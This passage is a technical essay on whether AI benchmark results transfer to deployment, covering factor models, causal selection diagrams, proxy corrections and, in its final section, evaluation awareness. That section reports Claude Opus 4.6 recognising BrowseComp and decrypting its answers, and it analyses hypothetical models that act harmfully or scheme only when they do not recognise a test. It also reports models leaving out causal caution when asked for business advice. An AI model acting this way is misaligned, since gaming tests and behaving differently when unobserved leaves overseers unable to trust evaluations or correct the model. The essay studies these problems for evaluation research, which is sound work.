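Model size is another candidate. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) studied 4,395 open-weight models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. In a standard factor model, one factor accounted for 72% of the common variance, and model size explained about 47% of the variation in that factor. Kearns concludes that this "general ability" is mainly a stand-in for size.

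The results only partly support that conclusion. Kearns also rescaled the scores to allow for guessing and for an S-shaped relation between ability and accuracy. This alone reduced the largest factor's share of the variance to 41%, and then adding model size left it at 41%. In Zhu's data, a similar rescaling raised the share to 91.8%. A factor's share depends heavily on such technical choices, so it is poor evidence about how many abilities models have.

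### Predicting unseen tasks

Prediction is a more demanding test, and Kearns used it to compare three methods. The simplest uses only model size. The second, an observational scaling law, summarises the scores by principal components, which are weighted sums chosen to capture as much of the variation as possible. It does not account for errors specific to one task. The third, Kearns's own hybrid model, accounts for these errors and lets size affect several abilities, which in turn affect the scores.

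Kearns held out one task at a time and estimated the abilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the lower 80% of scores on the held-out task to estimate how it depends on those abilities, and tested how well each method predicted the top 20%. This resembles forecasting how stronger models will do on a new kind of work. The average squared error on the rescaled scores was 1.156 for the hybrid, 1.473 for the observational scaling law and 3.561 for size alone.

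Predictions that used other scores were clearly better than those that used size alone. The hybrid did better than the scaling law on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of the gap in average error came from a single task about ordering events in time. Kearns compared the pure factor model with the hybrid only on how well each fitted the existing scores, so the experiment doesn't show whether including size improves predictions. Every task also came from the same benchmark, so generalizing to an unseen task is a far smaller step than generalizing to deployment.

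### The base model as a common cause

Developers often make new models by fine-tuning an existing base model, and a strong base model raises its descendants' scores across benchmarks. Two skills can then correlate across a leaderboard even if improving one doesn't improve the other. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) removes this effect by treating the base model as a common cause of all capabilities and comparing only models fine-tuned from the same base.

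Jin and colleagues analyzed the scores of 4,576 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard's six benchmarks. The leaderboard's base-model column often lists another fine-tuned version, so they had to infer the original base model from other information, which they managed for 3,360 models. In the full data, three weighted combinations of the benchmarks accounted for about 97% of the variance. These combinations were nearly the same for models descended from five common base models but clearly different for models descended from three others, including Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Pooling the whole leaderboard hides this difference.

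Jin and colleagues then looked for causal relations between three latent capabilities. They assumed that each benchmark score is a weighted sum of the capabilities, with the same weights for every base model. The capabilities can affect one another in a fixed order, but the strength of these effects may differ between base models. Their method has three steps:

1. Within each base model's descendants, find statistically independent sources of variation in the scores. This is possible if the sources do not follow a normal distribution.
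2. Look for one set of capabilities, common to all the base models, in which each capability depends only on its own source and on earlier capabilities.
3. Repeat this for every way of matching up the sources, and keep the match that comes closest to making them independent.

The best result, a misfit of 0.04 where zero would be perfect, came from the descendants of four base models: Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. Jin and colleagues left out a fifth, Qwen2-7B, because the fit was better without it, so the low misfit is partly due to selection. The recovered order runs from general reasoning to instruction following to advanced mathematics.

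These names also involve some choice. The method can't distinguish a later capability from a mixture of it and earlier ones, so Jin and colleagues picked the versions that best matched individual benchmarks. The second capability, for example, closely matches IFEval, a test of whether models follow precise instructions.

If the order is right, training a model to follow instructions should also improve its mathematics. Jin and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning base models on IFEval's own data, roughly 500 examples according to a project post under the same title (2025).

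| Base model | IFEval before | IFEval after | Hard maths before | Hard maths after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33% | 50% | 23% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36% | 55% | 29% | 32% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12% | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16% | 63% | 13% | 12% |

Only the two Qwen models improved at mathematics. Gemma was not among the four base models behind the causal result, and the estimated effect of instruction following on mathematics was already weaker for Llama. Still, Llama did not improve at mathematics even though its IFEval score rose by 38 points. The IFEval gains may also be partly specific to that test, since the training used its data.

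Jin and colleagues limit their causal conclusions to the four base models. When they added two smaller models, the first capability became a trade-off between general reasoning and instruction following, but the link from instruction following to mathematics remained. The first link in the chain is therefore less reliable than the second.

The Qwen results suggest that a higher mathematics score can partly reflect better compliance with the required answer format. This compliance would help a user whose software needs answers in a fixed form, but not one who needs harder problems solved. The leaderboard contains no deployment outcomes, so it can't show which kind of user is more common.

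### Causes or summaries

A factor, like a benchmark score, can predict deployment performance without causing it. The factor is a cause if raising it would raise benchmark scores and improve deployment performance. If it only describes how scores vary together among existing models, it is a summary of those scores.

The best argument that a general ability causes scores on many benchmarks comes from training. Jin and colleagues found that scores on BIG-Bench Hard follow an S-shaped curve as pretraining compute grows, and that fine-tuning changes them relatively little. Something that pretraining determines seems to raise many scores together. However, the common cause could be the training itself, since more compute might improve many separate skills at once. In that case, a factor model would still find one dominant factor, and improving some of these skills in other ways would leave the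 rest unchanged.

Skills may instead support one another directly. Stanford AIMS Lab contrasts the common-cause account with a network account, in which mastering one skill makes another task solvable and no general ability lies behind both. The two accounts can be very hard to distinguish. In the example with four loadings, the factor model gives a correlation of 0.42 between S₃ and deployment. A network with no direct link between those two, and with the other five correlations unchanged, gives 0.36. Detecting that difference with 80% power at the 5% level would take about 900 models even if the models were unrelated, and models on a leaderboard seldom are. *AI Cartography* (2026) sets out a factor model that allows for similarities between models from the same contributor.

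Psychologists say a test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Kearns explains two traditional requirements for this. Tests of the same ability should agree with one another (convergent validity), and they should agree less with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If a mathematics benchmark correlates as strongly with a history quiz as with other mathematics benchmarks, there is little evidence that its scores measure mathematical ability in particular.

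Kearns argues that factor models can nevertheless make evaluation more trustworthy. Users care whether a system can do mathematics, not how it scores on any one test. Each benchmark has its own flaws, such as leaked questions or wrong answer keys, and combining many benchmarks should reduce their influence. This works only for flaws that are unrelated across benchmarks. Shared flaws, such as a multiple-choice format or a developer's habit of training for every popular test, remain because a factor model counts whatever the benchmarks have in common as ability. Kearns, too, makes no causal claim for the factors, since the data are purely observational.

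Zhu proposes judging benchmarks by prediction as well as by factor structure. Prediction suits the problem of transfer better, because a forecast can be useful even if nobody knows what the factor is. Zhu predicted benchmarks from other benchmarks, but a company with deployment records could remove the trend in release dates and use the same procedure to predict the deployment outcome instead of a held-out benchmark. That would show how well its benchmark scores predict deployment outcomes among models of the same generation, which agreement among benchmarks cannot show.

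## When a hidden cause is more common in deployment than in testing

A mixed graph describes one population of cases, but transfer involves two, the test cases and the cases users supply. A company can measure everything about its test correctly and still make a bad forecast of deployment results if hard requests are more common in deployment. To correct the forecast, it has to know which mechanisms differ between the two populations.

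### Selection nodes and transportability

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, mark such differences on the graph. Their selection diagram is a causal graph that both populations share, with an extra arrow from a selection node, E, into every variable whose mechanism may differ between them. In the example with five variables, E → A would mean that a second company has a different release policy, and E → C that its models differ in capability. Leaving out an arrow is again a stronger assumption than drawing one. If no selection node points to D, models with the same capability and breadth of release have the same chance of success at both companies. Nothing learned at one company has to hold at the other if selection nodes point to every variable.

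A quantity is transportable if the available data determine its value in the target population, in every causal model that fits the selection diagram. The available data are experiments and observations from the first population and observations from the target. Pearl and Bareinboim's first example is a randomised trial in Los Angeles that estimates the effect of a treatment T on an outcome Y in each age group Z. New Yorkers are older on average, so the diagram has E → Z, and it has no other selection node. With P for Los Angeles and P* for New York, the effect in New York is

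P*(y | do(t)) = Σ_z P*(y | do(t), z) · P*(z | do(t))

= Σ_z P(y | do(t), z) · P*(z | do(t))

= Σ_z P(y | do(t), z) · P*(z)

The first line divides the population by age, which is always possible. The second line follows from the diagram, because once the arrows into T are removed, T and Z together separate E from Y, so people of the same age respond alike in both cities. The third line holds because the treatment doesn't change anyone's age. Researchers can therefore weight the age-specific results from Los Angeles by New York's age distribution, without running a trial in New York.

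An evaluator can use this formula with kinds of request in place of age groups and success rates in place of treatment effects, but only if the right variable was recorded. Suppose the trial had recorded language skills instead of age. Skills vary with age but don't affect the outcome. The records of skills in New York could look identical whether New Yorkers are older than Angelenos or are the same age and learn languages earlier. If they are the same age, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged. If they are older, weighting by skills gives the wrong answer, because people with equal skills differ in age between the cities.

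### The surgery estimator

Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2019), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, consider a hidden cause that stays the same while a policy that depends on it changes. A hospital wants to predict lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin relieves it. Smoking causes cancer, and it also leads doctors to prescribe aspirin because smokers are at risk of heart disease. Nobody recorded smoking, and hospitals differ in how they prescribe. Latent projection replaces smoking with a two-headed edge:

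cancer ↔ aspirin, cancer → pain, aspirin → pain, E → aspirin

Subbaswamy and colleagues call a recorded variable mutable if a selection node points to it after projection. Here only aspirin use is mutable.

Feature selection, a common remedy, keeps only the predictors whose relation to cancer is the same everywhere. It fails here because no predictors qualify, which leaves the model to give every patient the average risk. Aspirin is a collider on E → aspirin ↔ cancer, so a model that uses it depends on the hospital's policy. Chest pain is an effect of aspirin, so using pain alone opens the same path.

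The surgery estimator instead makes predictions as if someone had set each patient's aspirin use from outside:

P(cancer | pain, do(aspirin)) ∝ P(cancer) · P(pain | cancer, aspirin)

The sign ∝ means one must still divide by the total for cancer and no cancer. Neither factor depends on who gets aspirin, so a hospital can estimate both from its own records and other hospitals can use the result. For more complicated graphs, the algorithm searches for identifiable interventional distributions and keeps the one that predicts best on held-out data from the original population.

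An example with invented numbers shows what this achieves. Half of all patients smoke, and 20% of smokers and 4% of non-smokers have cancer. Among patients on aspirin, 40% of those with cancer and 10% of those without it have chest pain. The training hospital gives aspirin to 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers. The patient in this example has chest pain and takes aspirin.

| Who gets aspirin | True chance of cancer | Ordinary prediction from the training hospital | Surgery estimator |
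|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of smokers, 10% of others | 47% | 47% | 35% |
| The same share of both | 35% | 47% | 35% |
| 10% of smokers, 90% of others | 19% | 47% | 35% |

The surgery estimator gives the same prediction under every policy, but that prediction is exactly right only where the policy does not depend on smoking. The ordinary prediction is more accurate at the training hospital, because aspirin use there indicates smoking.

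Subbaswamy and colleagues found the same trade-off in simulations. Ordinary regression was more accurate near the training conditions, but its errors grew quickly as the prescription policy moved away from them. The surgery estimator remained accurate. A competing method should have chosen no predictors, but it kept all of them in 70% of 500 runs. The researchers also predicted hourly bicycle rentals in a season missing from the training data. Surgery had the lowest error of the four methods in three of eight tests and the highest in two. The researchers had to guess the causal graph for these data, and a wrong guess could explain the poor results.

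### Hard requests

The aspirin example assumes that every hospital has the same share of smokers. For an AI evaluation, the share of the hidden cause may be the very thing that differs. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10% of the requests in a test are hard, compared with 60% of users' requests. The model completes 50% of hard requests and 95% of easy ones, so its success rates are

Test: 0.1 × 0.50 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.905

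Use: 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.68

Nobody records difficulty (U). The company does record a feature X, perhaps whether the request comes with attached files. X appears in 80% of hard requests and 20% of easy ones, and has no effect of its own on success. The company can see that X is more common in use, at 56% of requests compared with 26% in the test. In the test, the model completed 81.2% of requests with X and 93.8% of those without it. Weighting these rates by the shares of X in use gives

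0.56 × 0.812 + 0.44 × 0.938 = 0.867

This removes only about a sixth of the error, because requests with X are hard much more often in use than in the test. The calculation assumes that they are equally likely to succeed in both, an assumption known as covariate shift.

| Requests | Hard, in test | Success, in test | Hard, in use | Success, in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With X | 31% | 81.2% | 86% | 56.4% |
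| Without X | 3% | 93.8% | 27% | 82.7% |

Label shift, another standard correction, does worse. It assumes that X is as common among successes in use as among successes in the test, and likewise for failures. X appears in 23% of the test's successes and 52% of its failures, so no mixture of the two can produce the 56% seen in use. Solving for the success rate anyway gives −16%, which at least shows that the assumption is wrong.

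In *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) call this a confounder shift. Every mechanism downstream of the hidden cause stays the same, but the feature, the outcome and the relation between them all change. They warn that the same statistical change can have several causes, which call for different remedies. The company's records of X and success fit at least three selection diagrams, each of which gives a different forecast.

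| Selection diagram | What changed | Forecast for use |
|---|---|---|
| E → X, U → X, U → success | Users attach files more often to requests of the same difficulty | 90.5% |
| E → X, X → success | Attached files themselves make a request harder, and users attach them more often | 86.7% |
| E → U, U → X, U → success | Hard requests are more common | 68% |

The company cannot tell which diagram is right from data on X and success in the test, and on X in deployment, however much it collects. It has to know something about why its users attach files, or collect other evidence.

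### What projection loses

In the correct diagram, the selection node points to difficulty, which is latent. Latent projection removes difficulty and leaves

E → X, E → success, X ↔ success

Subbaswamy and colleagues then split E into separate selection nodes, one for each recorded variable it points to. A single change in difficulty now looks like two unrelated changes, one in how users write requests and the other in how well the model handles them. If the company had recorded ten features that depend on difficulty, it would see eleven apparent changes and might look for eleven causes. The surgery estimator fails on this graph because every recorded variable is mutable.

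Yet only the share of hard requests has changed. As it varies, each rise of 10 percentage points in the share of requests with X must come with a fall of 7.5 points in the success rate. The projected graph permits any combination of changes in the two.

Facts about difficulty link the test to deployment. Difficulty has two levels, and at each level the success rate and the frequency of X are the same in the test and in deployment. A graph without a variable for difficulty cannot express these facts. An analyst can often remove a latent variable without losing anything important when studying a single population, but if its distribution differs between testing and deployment, it is usually better to keep the variable and defend some assumptions about it.

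### Finding the share of hard requests

The simplest solution is to pay people to label the test requests as hard or easy. The company then knows all four rates for the two levels of difficulty, and it can work out the share u of hard requests in use from X alone:

0.8 × u + 0.2 × (1 − u) = 0.56

The solution is u = 0.6, which gives the correct success rate of 68%. Nobody has to label or even read users' requests.

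Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies*, derive a formula that also corrects the prediction for each kind of request. With p for the test and q for use, one can always write

q(y | x) = Σᵤ q(y | x, u) · q(u | x)

Only the frequency of U changes, so q(y | x, u) = p(y | x, u). By Bayes' rule, q(u | x) is proportional to p(u | x) · q(u) / p(u). Therefore

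q(y | x) ∝ Σᵤ p(y | x, u) · p(u | x) · q(u) / p(u)

In the example, hard requests get a weight of 0.6 / 0.1 = 6, and easy ones get 0.4 / 0.9 = 0.44. For requests with X, these weights raise the chance of being hard from 31% to 86% and lower the predicted success rate from 81.2% to 56.4%.

The calculation requires overlap, meaning every kind of request that occurs in use must also occur in the test. If the test had no hard requests, the company would not know how often the model succeeds on the 60% of user requests that are hard, and its overall success rate could be anywhere from 38% to 98%.

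A rank condition must also hold so that the equations for the hidden shares have only one solution. If X were equally common in hard and easy requests, every value of u would satisfy them. With more than two levels of difficulty, X would need at least as many possible values as there are levels.

### Proxies for an unrecorded cause

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues show that the company can sometimes manage without any labels of difficulty. It needs a second proxy, W, in the test. Suppose W is whether the request mentions an earlier failed attempt, which is true of 90% of hard requests and 10% of easy ones. Among requests of equal difficulty, W must be unrelated to both X and success. The company's test records then contain these shares:

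| | All requests | With X | With W | With X and W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of test requests | 1 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Share that the model also completes | 0.905 | 0.211 | 0.1305 | 0.0531 |

Arrange each row as a 2 × 2 table, with "all" and "X" as its rows and "all" and "W" as its columns. Call the table for all requests M and the table for completed requests N. Each is the sum of a part from hard requests and a part from easy ones. Within each part, X and W are independent, so the rows are proportional and the determinant is zero. The model completes half of the hard requests whatever their features, so subtracting 0.5 × M from N removes the hard part entirely and leaves a table with a determinant of zero. Subtracting 0.95 × M does the same for the easy part. The two success rates are therefore the solutions λ of

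det(N − λM) = 0.0432λ² − 0.06264λ + 0.02052 = 0

The model succeeds on 50% of hard requests and 95% of easy ones. The company found these rates without anyone labeling requests as hard or easy. The same tables give the frequency of X in each group. Combining these frequencies with the share of X in deployment shows that 60% of requests there are hard, so the overall success rate is 68%.

The full method also lets X affect the outcome, but only through a recorded intermediate variable called a concept. In medicine, X might be a patient's raw test results and the concept a doctor's summary of them. The method fails if X also affects the outcome directly, or if there is any arrow between W and the other recorded variables. In addition to the overlap and rank conditions, the method requires the hidden groups to differ in their outcomes, because otherwise the two solutions for λ would coincide.

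Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues (2024), in *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation*, avoid reconstructing the hidden groups at all. They look for a "bridge function", which replaces the outcome with a number that depends only on recorded variables. In the example, the bridge h has one value for requests with X and another for requests without it. In the test, half of the requests with W have X, compared with 20.7% of those without W. The model completes 72.5% and 94.5% of these two groups, and h must have the same averages:

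0.500 × h(with X) + 0.500 × h(without X) = 0.725

0.207 × h(with X) + 0.793 × h(without X) = 0.945

The solution is h = 0.35 for requests with X and h = 1.10 for requests without it. The second value can exceed 1 because only the averages of h are success rates. The average is 0.50 among hard requests and 0.95 among easy ones, which matches the success rate in each group, so it equals the success rate in any mixture of the two. In deployment, where 56% of requests have X, the average is 0.56 × 0.35 + 0.44 × 1.10 = 0.68.

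Tsai and colleagues' bridge method doesn't estimate anything about the hidden cause directly, so the cause can be continuous and the analyst need not know how many levels it has. But the method requires data on X, the proxy and the concept from deployment, whereas Alabdulmohsin and colleagues need only X. If there is no concept, several test populations with different mixtures of the hidden groups can take its place. There must be at least as many populations as groups, and for a continuous hidden cause no finite number is enough in general.

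An evaluator should be cautious about the clean result in the example. Two binary proxies and a binary outcome give seven free probabilities, and the model has seven unknowns, so no information is left over to check its assumptions. If something other than difficulty connected X and W, so that they appeared together in 10% of test requests instead of 9%, the bridge method would forecast 72% instead of 68%. Sampling error is also larger than in a direct check. With 1,000 test requests, the forecast has a standard error of about 4.4 percentage points, even if the company knows exactly how common X is in deployment. Checking the outcomes of 1,000 deployment requests would give a standard error of 1.5 points.

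### How well proxies have worked

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested their method on simulated data in which the hidden group grew from 10% of cases to 90%. They measured accuracy by AUC, on which random guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | AUC after the shift |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.686 |
| Covariate shift correction | 0.327 |
| Label shift correction, using the true label shares | 0.685 |
| Proxies and concepts | 0.813 |
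| Same formula with the hidden group known | 0.917 |
| Training on labelled data from the new population | 0.919 |

Without any shift, the uncorrected model scored 0.956. The proxy method achieved a little over half the gain of a model trained on the new population. The covariate shift correction did worse than guessing. The researchers designed this case to make ordinary methods fail, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere. An estimator based more directly on their proof did worse than no correction when the proxy was very noisy.

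In similar simulations, the bridge method of Tsai and colleagues lost almost no accuracy as the hidden group grew. They also tested the method on real chest X-rays, although they created the shift by resampling. In the training data, 10% of women and 90% of men had an X-ray without abnormal findings, and these shares changed in the new population. The radiologist's report served as the concept and the patient's age as the proxy. With the report, the method recovered much of the lost accuracy. With two training populations in place of the report, it did no better than similar methods that made no correction. Tsai and colleagues suggest that two populations may have been too few or too alike.

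These are tests of prediction models, not AI evaluations. Good proxies may be hard to find in AI evaluations, because almost anything that reveals a request's difficulty, such as its length or the number of tools it needs, might also affect success directly.

### Conditions that are missing from the test

Both labels and proxies depend on overlap, and a test can easily lack it by holding constant something that varies in use. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) varies the purpose of the question. Okumura gave four models six descriptions of a correlation between using AI and some business result, such as a 40% reduction in the time spent writing reports. None of them was good evidence that AI had caused the result. In the academic framing, Okumura asked the models to examine the data "from the perspective of causal relationships". In the advisory framing, Okumura asked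 what management should do and how to present this at a meeting. Each model answered every prompt ten times. Okumura counted an answer as cautious if it named a specific alternative explanation, such as a simultaneous change in working methods.

| Model | Cautious answers, academic | Cautious answers, advisory | Advisory, after a request to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 17% | 93% |
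| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18% | 98% |
| GPT 5.5 | 100% | 17% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 7% | 73% |

For the last column, Okumura did a separate run in which she asked the models to reconsider each advisory answer in terms of causal relationships. The models could clearly find the alternative explanations, but they seldom mentioned them when asked for a recommendation. On a test with only academic questions, these models would get nearly perfect scores for caution. Reweighting the results could not reveal the problem, because the test would contain no advisory requests to weight more heavily. Such a gap between testing and deployment can arise whether or not a model recognises that it is being tested.

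Okumura chose the framing, so the differences come from the prompts rather than from the people who might write them. But the prompts differ in more than their purpose. The academic prompt and the request to reconsider both mention causal relationships, while the advisory prompt does not, so the models may have discussed causes only when asked to. The wording of the advisory question also had a large effect. When it asked how the company should judge the case, 34 of 40 answers were cautious, compared with only 1 of 200 when it asked for help with a proposal or an explanation.

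Okumura attributes the drop to training that rewards helpfulness, but the experiment did not vary training. All the prompts were in Japanese and about AI in business. Claude Opus 4.7 graded the answers, including its own, and Okumura checked 50 of the grades by hand.

A test can also leave out the user. Bean and colleagues gave the same ten medical scenarios to models alone and to people with a model's help, so a different mix of topics can't explain why the people did so much worse than the models alone. The two conditions differed in who wrote the messages, so a selection diagram has an arrow from E to the message.

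Bean and colleagues also checked whether cheaper tests would have predicted the trial's results. For each of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they compared the participants' results with the model's score on medical licensing exam questions about the same topics. The models' exam scores were higher than the participants' results in 26 of the 30, and the two were largely uncorrelated. The exam scores therefore did not show which models and scenarios were likely to cause trouble, as they would have if they had only been too high by a constant amount.

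Next, Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated users got better and less varied results than real people, and their results only weakly predicted the real ones. Simulation adds a user to the test, but the user's messages still come from a different mechanism than in deployment. To include the deployment mechanism in the test, a developer has to recruit people, as Bean and colleagues recommend.

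### Several steps from a benchmark to a decision

Even a trial with real people may be only one step in a longer argument. A company might infer medical knowledge from an exam score, good advice from medical knowledge, and better health from good advice. Reynolds (2026) argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that good evidence for each step doesn't guarantee good evidence for the whole, because the studies behind the steps may differ in the system they examine, the population, the conditions, the outcome or the period. If they do, someone has to supply evidence that bridges the difference. Reynolds mentions sellers of legal research tools who advertised that the tools' design kept them free of hallucinations. A later evaluation found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries.

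Reynolds calls a result projectible if the evidence justifies extending it from observed cases to particular unobserved ones. In Reynolds's account, transportability gives stronger results for a narrower kind of extension. It gives conditions for determining a causal effect in a new population, but it doesn't establish whether a score should be called "reasoning", whether lawyers will catch a product's errors, or whether a decision based on these judgments is wise. Reynolds offers no comparable theorems for these other steps and recommends using the formal causal conditions wherever a claim is causal.

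The boundary is a little less sharp than this suggests. Pearl and Bareinboim note that their method can also transfer purely statistical findings, and the forecast for hard requests was an ordinary success rate. A selection diagram could also include a lawyer's review or a patient's decision as variables, if someone had data on them. No diagram can show whether a score measures the ability it is named after.

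The medical trial connects the models' answers to the decisions of people who read a written scenario, but such a chain can still break when the result is applied to patients. Patients may describe their own symptoms differently and take the advice more seriously, so applying the result to them requires another selection diagram and more evidence.

Butler and colleagues add that working practices, policy targets and professional norms can affect an AI system's performance as much as any factor analysts usually put in a graph, and that some of these may be hard to describe formally. If an evaluator suspects that such a factor affects the outcome differently in deployment than in testing, the graph should include a selection node pointing at the outcome itself. The test results then no longer determine the success rate in deployment, so the company needs outcomes from real users.

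## When the model recognises that it is being tested

A model may also behave differently in a test because it recognises the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes this happening on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. In some cases, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was being tested on BrowseComp and decrypted the answers. Users' own questions have no answer key, so the model could not answer them this way.

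Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. The term need not imply consciousness. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, use it only as evidence that features of the test affect behaviour. Developers rarely record what a model has recognised, so recognition is usually a latent variable. It is a latent confounder only if it also causes two or more recorded variables, which it often does not do within a single model.

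### Recognition as a link in a chain

Suppose a developer can send the same harmful requests to one model either as a test or through its product. The test setting produces cues, such as unusually tidy wording or a fictional company. The cues lead the model to recognise the test, and recognition changes its behaviour:

setting → cues → recognition → behaviour

Recognition is a mediator, a variable that transmits the effect of one variable to another. If the developer records only the setting and the behaviour, latent projection gives

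setting → behaviour

The graph has no two-headed edge between the setting and the model's answer, because no path between them has an arrowhead at the setting. The arrow from the setting to the answer means that moving a request from the test to the product can change the answer.

Suppose the model recognises half of the requests in the test and none in the product, and that recognition raises its chance of refusing by 10 percentage points. If it refuses 75% of the requests in the product, it will refuse 80% in the test. The developer can measure this 5-point difference by sending the same requests in both settings, without knowing anything about recognition.

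A difference between a model's behaviour in testing and in deployment does not by itself show that recognising the test caused it. The test may also have different tools from the product, as in the simulation that failed to predict how often GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator. Recognition and a difference in tools produce the same arrow after projection, and the same selection node if the graph treats testing and deployment as two populations. To isolate the effect of recognition, a researcher has to change it while keeping the rest of the setting the same, for example by adding a sentence that reveals the test.

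### Hidden common causes of recognition and behaviour

A two-headed edge may be necessary once the records include whether the model recognised the test. Suppose half of the requests in the same invented test are blatantly harmful and half are subtly harmful. The model recognises the test more often when a request is blatant, and it is also more likely to refuse a blatant request whether or not it recognises the test.

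| Harmful requests | Recognised as a test | Refused if recognised | Refused if not recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | 80% | 95% | 85% |
| Subtle | 20% | 75% | 65% |

Recognising a test raises the model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points for each kind of request. The overall difference is 22 points, because the model refuses 91% of the requests it recognises as tests and 69% of the others. It is larger because most of the recognised requests are blatant, and the model refuses blatant requests more often anyway. If nobody records how blatant a request is, the graph needs both recognition → behaviour, for the effect of recognition, and recognition ↔ behaviour, for the hidden common cause.

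This is a problem for evaluators who want to discard the transcripts in which a model recognised the test. Here the remaining transcripts would give a forecast refusal rate of 69%, but the model refuses 75% of the same requests in deployment. Keeping every transcript gives 80%, which is slightly closer.

In usage logs, a user's purpose can be the hidden common cause of cues and behaviour. Someone with an urgent medical problem may write hastily and include personal details, which makes the message look real, and the model may answer more carefully because the stakes are high. Someone trying out the model may send a tidy textbook question with nothing at stake. If the log does not record purpose, projection gives cues ↔ behaviour, in addition to any effect of the cues themselves. Comparing answers to natural and artificial-looking messages would then mix the effect of recognition with the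 effect of the stakes. A researcher could avoid this by adding a cue to messages at random.

Traits that differ between models can also require a two-headed edge. In the five-variable example, suppose that recognising tests raises a model's score (S) but does not affect its deployment outcome (D). Like extra training (B), the ability to recognise tests is then not a common cause of S and D. But capability (C) may improve both a model's recognition of tests and its success with users. If the company records how often each model recognises tests but not its capability, the graph needs a two-headed edge between that rate and D. Models that recognise more tests might then do better in deployment, even though recognition does not cause the better outcome.

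### Dependence in only some contexts

A hidden flaw may affect behaviour only when the model does not recognise a test. Suppose versions of a model with the flaw act harmfully in 20% of the risky tasks that they take to be real. In tasks that they recognise as tests, they do so in 1% of cases. Versions without the flaw act harmfully in 1% of cases either way. Behaviour is then independent of the flaw in one context and dependent on it in the other, a pattern called context-specific independence. With x for the flaw, y for behaviour and c for the context,

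P(y | x, c) = P(y | c)

holds when c is a recognised test and fails when c is an apparently real task.

An ADMG cannot record this pattern. It has the arrow flaw → behaviour whether the flaw matters in every context or only in some. M-separation applies to whole variables, not to their individual values. An ADMG also uses the same two-headed edge for a hidden cause that affects behaviour only in deployment as for one that affects it in every context.

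A developer who compares the versions only on tests that the versions recognise will correctly find them equally safe on those tests. But an analyst who removed the arrow because of this result would wrongly predict that the versions also behave alike in deployment. The analyst could draw a separate graph for each context, with the arrow in only one, but this requires knowing which contexts matter, and the analyst cannot learn that from the test results.

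### What a test score leaves open

Vishwarupe and colleagues define a quantity for the gap between contexts, the Evaluation Differential (ED). For a given property, such as refusing harmful requests, it is

ED = P_T − P_D

where P_T is the model's average score in test-like contexts and P_D is its average score on the same tasks in contexts that resemble ordinary use. If only the context differs, the ED measures the effect that the arrow setting → behaviour represents, whether or not recognition causes it.

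They prove that an average over both kinds of context cannot determine the ED. Their proof compares two policies, which are rules for how a model responds:

| Policy | Score in test-like contexts | Score in deployment-like contexts | Average | ED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Second | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

An evaluator who reported the two contexts separately would see the difference. The problem is worse when a test has no deployment-like contexts, as is the case for many real tests. The first policy would then get a perfect score, and so would a policy that behaved perfectly everywhere.

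How much an unknown ED matters depends on the claim. If a model completes a difficult task in a test, it can do so under those conditions, whatever its ED. But a claim that some behaviour stays below a limit can be false in deployment. In an example by Vishwarupe and colleagues, a model schemes in 5% of test cases and the limit is 10%. If the ED is −20 percentage points, the rate in deployment is 25%.

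Measuring the ED requires a version of each task that is set in a believable deployment context and scored by the same rule. Some tasks, such as competitive benchmarks and specially built attack scenarios, exist only as tests. For these, Vishwarupe and colleagues would classify a claim about deployment as undetermined.

### How little a passive test may reveal

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) calculates how badly an evaluator can do when a model behaves differently on inputs that are rare in testing. A latent variable z equals 1 for these inputs and 0 for all others. A safe model and an unsafe model give the same outputs when z is 0 and different ones when z is 1, which is a case of context-specific independence.

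The evaluator does not know which of the two models is under test and wants to estimate its average loss in deployment, where loss measures harm from 0 to 1. The evaluation is passive, meaning that the evaluator draws inputs at random from a fixed test distribution and sees only the outputs. For any method of estimation, the expected absolute error for at least one of the two models is no smaller than

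(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

- m is the number of test inputs.
- ε is the largest share of inputs with z = 1 that the test distribution may contain.
- δ is the smallest share of such inputs in deployment.
- L is the difference in the unsafe model's average loss between inputs with z = 1 and inputs with z = 0.

With ε = 0.0001, m = 1,000, δ = 0.2 and L = 1, the bound is 0.05 × 0.905, or about 0.045. The factor of 0.905 is the chance that none of the 1,000 test inputs has z = 1. When none does, both models give the same test results, although their deployment losses differ by at least 0.2. Any estimate based on those results therefore has an error of at least 0.1, averaged over the two models. The expected error for at least one model must then be at least 0.1 × 0.905 ≈ 0.09, so Srivastava's bound could be about twice as large.

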